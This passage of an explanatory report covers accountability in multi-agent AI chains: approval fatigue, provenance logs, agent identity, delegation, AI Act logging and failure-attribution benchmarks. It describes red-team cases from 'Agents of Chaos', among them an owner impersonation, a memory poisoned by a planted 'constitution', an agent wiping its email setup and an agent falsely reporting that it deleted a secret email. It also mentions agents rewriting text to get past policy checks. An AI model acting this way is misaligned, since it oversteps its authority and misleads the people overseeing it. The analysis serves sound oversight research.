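Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This figure is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most of those requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so people seem to engage more with a few large choices than with a stream of small ones. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that approving a plan does not protect against errors in carrying it out.

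In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action were selective. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones, spending about eight seconds on each. Thirty of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the call, since Yan defined excess by the assigned task, not by what participants wanted.

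A second group of 44 decided on only the ten actions that an AI model passed on to them, and approved 46.1% of the excessive ones. A third group of 35 first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked for approval, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions.

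The people who saw the most prompts were the strictest, so fatigue alone doesn't explain this pattern. Perhaps writing rules made the third group feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups aren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some of the third group separately and its members saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. But all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported high control.

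Human reviewers can make an effort to check an agent's work and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent's steps. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual detailed display. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A city that gave its caseworkers a better summary might also make them faster and more confident without making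 them more accurate, unless the summary showed the fact that mattered.

The effort needed to disagree also affects whether reviewers correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

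The best counter-evidence comes from studies of experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies without evidence of the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an identification task. The general public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point.

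A caseworker is closer to these experts than to a crowdworker, so the worst figures probably overstate the danger in a benefits office. But an expert who approves 180 notices an hour is working under the conditions in which Anthropic's testers did worst. Attackers may exploit this too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The Consensus also reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, so their oversight may be better than that of someone who clicks on every prompt.

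### The moral crumple zone

An approver who misses an error that the system made hard to see can still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article to describe this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to work out what was happening. Much of the public discussion then centred on pilot error.

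Lee and colleagues interviewed bank staff who had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. One banker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The researchers call such workers "explainers-of-record" and describe their position as an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which people stay answerable for outcomes that a system now decides. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical costs or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them little means of recording the exception or changing the result.

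Bankers who understand the case need a way to override the system. The caseworker can already formally refuse but knows too little to use that power, and so needs the evidence.

The study offers Elish limited support because each role came from a single sector, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the role from that of the sector. It also shows that workers had to explain decisions, not that anyone punished them for the system's mistakes. Observers don't always blame the human, either. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people attributed more causal responsibility to the AI when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, and more to the human when the human set both. But that human gave the orders at the start, and an approver near the end of a chain might receive more blame.

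SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a related idea from a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society*, the "responsibility cascade". On this view, a process gradually drains of moral responsibility as agents carry out one step after another. This can happen in the same chain as the crumple zone, where responsibility piles up on one person. The vendor leaves out a check because a person will approve the result, the city shortens the approval because the vendor tested the system, and after the harm everyone blames the caseworker. The image of draining is misleading in one respect, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that later participants use up, and the vendor's omission is just as serious a fault after someone else signs the notice.

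### The case for a named person

None of this refutes the common advice to name a human who answers for each system. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. According to SmarterArticles, 72% of the 29 who responded agreed that it will. The article presenting the results recommended naming an accountable human for every decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommended governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is far easier than governing the whole system, so organisations may do only the former.

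That is a real danger, but naming nobody is worse for the family, who would have nobody to ask. The advice fails when the person named is just whoever gave the last approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a better basis for choosing. It holds that the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, is strictly answerable for what the agent does, whether or not they were at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the principal controls the agent mainly by setting its aims and limits in advance, and doesn't need to monitor it constantly.

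In the benefits office, this points to the official who let an agent stop payments and decided what caseworkers would see. That official could have required a birth-date check or a month's delay, so is the right person to explain why neither existed. The caseworker still has to explain the 20 seconds, but only as one employee working within a procedure that someone else designed.

The paper acknowledges that strict answerability has a drawback, because it redistributes moral luck. Two officials might approve identical systems, but only the one whose city happened to have two residents with the same name would have to answer for a lost home. This seems tolerable if answering means explaining and repairing, as it did in Thompson's proposal to appoint named people to watch over an organisation's structure, but much less tolerable if it means dismissal. The answerable person also has to be named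 before anything goes wrong, so that a caseworker who notices that the summaries lack birth dates knows whom to tell.

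## Recording who did what in a chain of agents

The official who answers for the benefits chain can explain a mistake only if the chain kept a record of it. Most software keeps logs, but these mainly list what each program did. The family's lawyer also needs to know what each agent received, from whom and on whose authority. A provenance record provides this by linking every input, instruction and action to the agent, tool or person that produced it.

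### Why ordinary logs break at handoffs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical gap in agent logs. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on. The add-on calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call, but not A's delegation or that B chose the add-on while running. An investigator would start with B, although the mistake may lie in what A asked for.

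Logs often omit retries and approvals too. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent complied with the policy or found a way around it.

A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the benefits log contains no comparison of birth dates, the assessment agent may have skipped the comparison or made it without logging it. The record therefore needs an entry for every required check, including any an agent skipped.

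### What a record of the benefits example would contain

| Handoff | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| City to retrieval agent | Who opened the case and why, which file it concerns, what the agent may do and until when |
| Retrieval agent to lookup tool | The exact query, the tools available, the instruction that led to this one, and the full reply, including the namesake's birth date |
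| Retrieval agent to assessment agent | The income record exactly as passed on, and the version of the city's file used with it |
| Assessment agent to drafting agent | The calculation of 4,800 euros, the rules applied, and an entry stating that no identity check took place |
| Drafting agent to caseworker | The notice and the summary as they appeared on the screen, and which files the caseworker could open |
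| Caseworker to payment agent | The decision, the time it took, the version of the notice approved, and what the approval permits |
| Payment agent to payment system | The command, the system's own confirmation, and any failed attempts |

The second row could settle whether the retrieval agent or the lookup company made the mistake. If the query contained only a name, the agent's query was too vague. If it also contained the parent's birth date, the company returned a record that did not match the request.

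### An identity for each agent

An identity ties an entry in the record to one agent. This fails if the agent uses a person's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this practice as common. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that audit logs then cannot distinguish the agent from the person. If the payment agent used the caseworker's account, the log would list the caseworker as the one who stopped the benefit.

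NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. But an identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that standards work has often blurred the two. If the city ran 50 copies of the assessment agent and one had outdated instructions, an investigator could not identify that copy from the product's name. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent.

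Many agents use an API key, a fixed code that gives access to a service, and anyone who gets the key can use it. Newer methods require the sender to present a token and also prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a stolen token is much less useful.

Agents may also misjudge who is giving them instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this and other weaknesses by letting 20 AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. The study describes eleven cases of failure and five of unsuccessful attacks.

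In one of those five, a researcher posed as the owner of two agents and emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the same Discord account. Had the story been true, the impostor would have answered and kept their trust, so verifying an identity requires some evidence from outside the channel in doubt.

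### A signed delegation

An identity shows which agent acted, but not whether it was allowed to. To show that, the record needs a delegation that names the principal the agent acts for, the agent, the task, the limits and an expiry date. The principal adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If someone changes the text, the signature no longer matches. An agent that delegates part of the task should pass on no more authority than it received.

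In the benefits example, the city could allow the retrieval agent to read income records but not change payments. The payment agent would need a separate delegation, valid only for the notice the caseworker approved. If the payment agent stopped a different family's benefit, the record would show that it had exceeded its authority.

Tobin South and other researchers have proposed delegation of this kind for AI agents. Nian and colleagues point out that it covers the moment of authorisation but not everything the agent does afterwards. It also fails if the limits are vague, since a delegation to "process this case" might cover stopping the benefit without any approval. A valid signature proves that someone used the principal's key, not that the principal understood the request. NIST warns that approval fatigue makes a click on "allow" weaker evidence of consent.

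### Inputs and tool results

A log may record that an agent queried a database without recording the query or the answer. Nian and colleagues call such an action covered but not recoverable. In their framework, an auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. One missing field can be enough to prevent a decision. For example, if the record omits the namesake's birth date, an auditor cannot check whether the two dates matched, however many other events the log contains.

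The record should keep the content an agent read, or a secure copy of it, because the content behind a link may later change. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher planted a "constitution" in an agent's memory as a document that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the link to it with a second agent. A log of the link alone would not show which version either agent had followed.

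It is harder to record why an agent chose a tool. The record can include the available tools, the instructions in force, and the agent's explanation. But that explanation is also model output, and it may not describe what led to the choice.

For the same reason, an agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence. One agent in the study reported deleting a secret email that the owner could still see in the mailbox. The payment system's confirmation is therefore better evidence than the payment agent's summary. Even a perfect record of inputs, however, would not reveal that the recorded income belonged to a stranger unless someone compared the birth dates.

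### What the approver saw

A log entry that reads "approved by caseworker" omits most of the information needed to assign responsibility. The record should show what was on the caseworker's screen, which files they could open, which they did open, and how long they took to decide. It should also include earlier attempts, since a caseworker might judge a notice differently if they knew that a check had blocked the first version.

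This part of the record can protect the caseworker by proving that the summary lacked a birth date, but it cannot prove what the caseworker understood. Someone may open a file and miss the relevant line, or approve quickly because an identical case came up an hour earlier. This data can also become a tool for monitoring staff. If a city recorded every pause but not the workload it had imposed, the record would contain evidence against employees but little against the city.

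### Protection against later alteration

The city has an interest in what the record contains, so the family needs some assurance that nobody has changed it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together.
- Level 2: each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
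- Level 3: the system also signs entries, so an outsider can check them without relying on the system that wrote them.

Someone who controls both the log and the signing key could still rewrite the whole sequence and sign it again. The city could prevent this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside body, which would then notice any change to earlier entries. Protection also has to start when the system writes the entry, because a signature added after the family complains proves only that the record has not changed since it was signed. None of these methods detects an entry that was false or incomplete from the start.

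### Measuring how much a log can answer

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log preserves responsibility. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that an investigator can trace all the way from whoever carried them out to the person or organisation that started the work. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the investigator can trace along that path before it breaks off.

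Suppose the benefits log records everything except the handoff from the retrieval agent to the assessment agent.

| Action | Full path back to the city | Parties traced |
|---|---|---|
| Income lookup | Lookup tool, retrieval agent, city | 3 of 3 |
| Calculation | Assessment agent, retrieval agent, city | 1 of 3 |
| Draft notice | Drafting agent, assessment agent, retrieval agent, city | 2 of 4 |
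| Approval | Caseworker, drafting agent, assessment agent, retrieval agent, city | 3 of 5 |
| Payment stop | Payment agent, caseworker, drafting agent, assessment agent, retrieval agent, city | 4 of 6 |

The investigator can trace only one of the five actions completely, so attribution completeness is 1/5, or 20%. The depth is (3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.6, compared with 4.2 for a complete log. One missing handoff broke the path behind every later action. Depth alone can mislead, because the broken path behind the payment stop is longer than the complete one behind the lookup. Even perfect scores on both measures would not reveal the mix-up, because neither measure depends on what the entries contain.

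*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three sets of results. In one, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. This evidence is indirect because a security flaw is not the same as a gap in a log. The raw count may also overstate the problem. When the researchers scanned a larger platform, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, an automatic filter classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

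One program checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a poor reason not to keep records. But the program recorded which agent made the call more reliably than it recorded the delegations behind the call, which matter most in a chain.

The third set concerns missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in agents' words and later used them to identify which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, they attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. That might give an investigator a lead, but it would be weak evidence in court. Nian and colleagues built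 all three tools themselves and have not yet completely audited any deployed system.

### Provenance from the design stage

A log that begins when the agents start running misses decisions that people made earlier. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that measure each component's contribution, allow people to trace it, and arrive early enough for someone to intervene. They would collect this information at several stages:

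1. During design, the developers map how the parties, models and tools depend on each other.
2. While the chain runs, it produces a structured record of each step, and a monitor estimates the risk of failure.
3. Before deployment, each party documents its obligations and the limits within which it may intervene. The parties also test the combinations of components likely to run together and rehearse their response to an incident.
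4. Over the longer term, researchers look for harms that build up across many interactions, such as a gradual loss of choice for users.

The benefits chain most lacked the third stage, which would have required the vendor, the lookup company and the city to write down who checks that an income record belongs to the right person. If all three had left the task to someone else, the gap would have been visible before any family lost its benefit. Hu and colleagues also want evidence of what each party knew or should have known, which a log of tool calls cannot supply.

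Their experiments tested monitors on four sets of agent tasks. From the first part of a run, the monitors predicted failure better than chance. In web-browsing tasks, for example, one warning sign was a badly aimed search, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through and carried an estimated failure risk of 51%. That is early enough to call a person, but stopping every such run would also stop many that would have succeeded. A chain can also harm someone while completing its task without any apparent trouble, as the benefits chain did. Hu and colleagues also assign warning signs to particular parties, as a first step towards a "responsibility tensor" that would divide responsibility among them, but that assignment is their interpretation and the monitors did not measure it.

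### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems such as the city's chain. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers.

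These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

Even then, the articles will specify minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. They do not expressly require signed delegations, a copy of the approver's screen or hashes to protect the record. Because the vendor and the city must each keep only the logs "under their control", the record is also split between them, and the lookup company may have no duty under these articles if it supplies only data. Six months is also short, since a family that loses its benefit, then its flat, and only then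 finds a lawyer could easily arrive after the logs are gone.

### Where the identity standards stand

Several building blocks already exist, but there is no agreed way to combine them for chains of agents that cross company boundaries. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives running software an identity that other systems can check. Newer work, such as WIMSE and Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry identity and authority across several systems.

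In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST said guidelines would follow in the coming months. The same month, in NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking how to identify agents and which standards to adapt. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September, and the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. These documents are useful groundwork, but they don't yet give a city a complete standard to write into a contract.

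Other bodies are at a similar stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity at its recent meeting in San Francisco, including in a session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names six more organisations working on parts of AI standards, though she finds less duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect. The US government is no further ahead as a user of AI agents. In August, it had no unified system for identifying them across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

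### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

The record that would help the family would also contain a lot of information about other people. It would hold the caseworker's every click and the income of a stranger whose only connection with the case is a common name. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts who saw a paradox because logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. Flanagan adds that agents' records may reveal what someone was trying to achieve. An instruction to find a flight to a job interview without the employer finding out discloses far more than airline searches do.

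Possible remedies include giving each reader access only to the relevant entries, deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an incident, and proving an agent's authority without naming its user. Nobody has yet established how much a record can leave out and still support an audit, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. For a benefits office, not knowing who acted is the worse risk, so it should record fully and restrict access strictly.

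Storage is probably the smallest of these problems. If each case produced five megabytes of records, 100,000 cases a year would need 500 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Securing the data and keeping it searchable costs more. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such costs favour large companies, and reply that lack of trust holds back adoption more than lack of infrastructure does. That may be true of the market as a whole, but a small vendor would still have to pay for the work.

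Trade secrets are harder to overcome. The vendor may refuse to disclose its agents' instructions, and the model developer may refuse to explain a change to the model. A vendor could deposit a hash of its instructions and keep the text confidential until a court asked for it. The hash would prove whether the text was the original, but it would be useless if the vendor had deleted the text. Jenkins and colleagues note that the logs needed for oversight may belong to another company. The family might then need a court to order disclosure, as Hamoudi did against Frontex.

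### A complete record can leave fault open

The first case in *Agents of Chaos* is unusually well documented, yet its researchers could not settle who was responsible. A researcher, Natalie, asked her colleague Chris's agent, Ash, to keep a secret password and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After Natalie pressed further, it suggested resetting the whole email account, called this a "nuclear" option and asked her to confirm, which she did twice. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which Chris had to reinstall, but the secret email remained on the provider's server.

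The conversations record the sequence of events almost line by line, but Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with Natalie, who made the request; the agent; Chris, who set no access controls; the framework's developers, who allowed unrestricted commands; or the model's provider, whose training left the agent open to such pressure.

A signed delegation would have established that Natalie had no authority over the account, but not whether Chris should have restricted the agent or the developers should have made restrictions the default. Those questions depend on what each of them had a duty to do, and a log can only record what they did. In the benefits example, a good record would likewise prove that the assessment agent never compared the birth dates, and tools that search for the faulty step could start from there. Whether the vendor or the city should have made sure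 the agent compared the dates depends on their contract, the law and what each could reasonably expect of the other.

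## Locating the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, at which step, made the error that led to a failed result. It begins only when someone knows the result was wrong, which in the benefits example would be when the family complains. Developers use it to repair their systems. The family's lawyer might hope to use the same finding to show who was at fault, which is much harder to establish.

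### Marking the decisive error

To test attribution tools, researchers collect logs of failed runs and ask people to mark the decisive error in each. A tool then reads the same logs without the marks. Its agent accuracy is the share of runs in which it names the right agent, and its step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run and a tool can name the right agent but the wrong step.

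The scores depend on how the decisive step is defined. The *Mechanistic Study* uses the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run can still recover until the checker misses the error, so the second definition picks out the checker's step. In the benefits example, the first definition picks out the lookup that produced a stranger's record, while the second picks out the caseworker's step if checking identities was part of the caseworker's job. Two annotators using different definitions could therefore agree about every event and still attribute the failure to different steps.

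Annotators who share a definition agree fairly well, at least on short runs. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120.

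For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure, with no guidance on what a correct run would look like. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one analyst may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that it is often wrong to assume a single root cause. Free marking produces more disagreement than choosing one step under a shared definition, but it is closer to a real dispute, in which each party argues from its own idea of how the chain should have worked.

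### Who&When

Most of this research builds on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs. Software assembled the agent teams in 126 of them, and the other 58 come from hand-built systems with longer logs. Its creators tested a language model as a judge in three ways:

1. All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
2. Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive error.
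3. Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that these judges' best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what agents produced but not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the runs, a developer could not reliably find the error from such a log. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with full inputs and settings. When they removed this information, their main method's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

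### Reading, replaying and tracing

Judges also do worse as logs get longer. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a filter, DuoTrace, that shortens the log before the judge reads it. DuoTrace learns from successful runs what normal steps look like and scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is. The judge then reads only the most unusual 20% of steps and their immediate neighbours. With GPT-5 as the judge, step accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%. But the filter may miss an error that looks ordinary, such as a lookup that returns a complete, well-formed income record for the wrong person.

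Replaying the run tests a suspicion instead of relying on a judge's reading:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step's output with a corrected one.
3. Let the rest of the chain run again.
4. Check whether the result is now right, and repeat the test if the models' answers vary from run to run.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) treats such a rerun as a requirement. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Reruns have been more useful for creating test data. *AgenTracer* labels failed runs by replaying them and by planting errors. *Who&When Pro* replays the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the runs that this turns from success into failure, which gave it 12,326 failures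 with a known cause. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

Replay is a practical version of the but-for test, and it has the same limits. In the benefits example, it could show that any one of several corrections would have saved the family's flat, but it would give no basis for choosing between them. It also can't rerun the caseworker's decision, so someone would have to guess what the caseworker would have done with a better summary.

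A third method traces the error backwards through a graph of the agents' messages. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one model divides the log into actions and notes what each received and produced. It links an earlier action to a later one only if the later one reused something connected with the failure. A second model checks the graph against the log, and a third then follows the links back from a suspicious action. The third model moves to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there, and it stops when no earlier action explains the error.

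In the benefits example, tracing back from the stopped payment to the notice, then the 4,800 euros and finally the income record would show where the wrong income entered the chain. The missing comparison of birth dates is harder to find this way, because a check that nobody made leaves no output to trace.

With the same model, the full method raised step accuracy on Who&When's automatically generated runs from 46.4% to 55.2%. Bakish and colleagues also tried a much simpler change, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which raised the accuracy of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 20.6% to 48.4%. A city that wants its failures investigated could start by asking for logs that are laid out clearly, for example with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together.

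### Where accuracy stands

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported what appears to be the best overall result on Who&When. They combined DuoTrace with CORRECT, a judge that uses lessons from earlier failures.

| Test | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original three judge methods (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, August 2026, all runs | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, August 2026, generated runs only | 72.2% | 58.7% |
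| Who&When, August 2026, hand-built runs only | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| TraceElephant, full logs and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Some of this progress came from RAFFLES, a 2025 method that found the exact step in 51.6% of the generated runs and 22.4% of the hand-built ones, according to Bakish and colleagues.

Small differences between methods mean little, since CORRECT without the filter scored 38.1% on the generated runs in one comparison and 51.6% in another that used a different model. The gap between short and long runs is more reliable because it appears in several studies. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested long runs from another collection. A specialised tool found the exact step in 28% to 31% of cases, and a plain judge found it in 2% to 4%.

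Results look better if near misses count. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the error in 84% of the generated runs. But similar runs collected by In and colleagues average only eight steps, so a window of three steps on either side can cover most of the log.

A high score can also come from a quirk of the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was correct in 67% to 96% of cases on its data. Most of those failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, and the convention was to mark the point where it gave up. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif want researchers to report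 how far a tool beats the best rule of this kind.

### A rule for planner, executor and critic

If the correct answer is known at every stage, a simple rule can replace the judge. In October 2025, Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it and a critic reviews the result. If the critic's final answer is wrong, the rule locates the origin of the error as follows:

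1. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the error began with the critic.
2. Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, it began with the executor.
3. Otherwise, it began with the planner.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The planner chooses C, the executor corrects this to B, and the critic changes it to D. The planner made the first mistake, but the executor repaired it, so the final error began with the critic. If all three had chosen C, the final error would have begun with the planner.

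Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper's text and tables list different versions) on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school exam material. Later stages seldom changed whether an answer was right, and when they did, they usually corrected a wrong answer.

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor damaged | Critic repaired | Critic damaged |
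|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Structured handoffs, which pass on each answer in a fixed format, helped some chains more than others. They raised accuracy on the programming questions from 61.4% to 97.6% when Claude filled all three roles, but made little difference on the logic questions and slightly lowered accuracy in a few combinations.

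Barrak concludes that most unrepaired failures begin with the planner. This result comes partly from the rule, under which a critic that overlooks an existing mistake never counts as its origin. In the benefits example, the rule would place the origin at the lookup, and the caseworker's approval would not count. Chen and colleagues' definition could point to the caseworker instead. Each answer follows from a decision about how much to expect of a checker, not from a discovery about the chain. The rule also requires a correct answer for every stage, which real chains rarely have.

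Some errors don't belong to any one stage. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure based on more than 1,600 runs, which showed that breakdowns in coordination and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. In the benefits chain, the developers of the retrieval and assessment agents might each have left the birth-date check to the other team. Both agents would then have worked as designed, and the fault would lie in the handoff.

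### Audita and shared causes

Du and Chen designed Audita, published in August 2026, for harms with several causes or none. It needs a signed record of every message and a list of the duties that each agent, person or company had accepted beforehand. After someone defines the harmful outcome, the system works in four steps:

1. It discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of actions or omissions that made the difference, and gives each party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.
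3. It reruns the events without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
4. It compares each party's conduct with its duties and reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in the law of negligence.

Suppose two controllers each order a robot arm to move while a worker is within reach, and either order alone would have injured the worker. Under the but-for test, neither order counts as a cause, because the other would still have caused the injury. Audita gives each controller a degree of one half. These degrees are not shares of the damages and need not add up to one. If a safety lock had stopped the second order before it reached the arm, its sender would receive zero for the injury, although the report could still record a breach of duty. If a supervisor had a duty to halt the arm and failed to, that failure would count as a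 cause like any other.

Du and Chen prove Audita's strongest guarantee, which is that it never finds a party culpable unless that party's own recorded conduct breached a duty. They tested this with 600 simulated attacks in which a malicious insider arranged events so that an innocent party helped cause the harm. Audita detected the causal link every time and never found the innocent party culpable. If someone deletes evidence, Audita reports a wider range of responsibility and flags the missing evidence, so the deletion does not simply clear the culprit.

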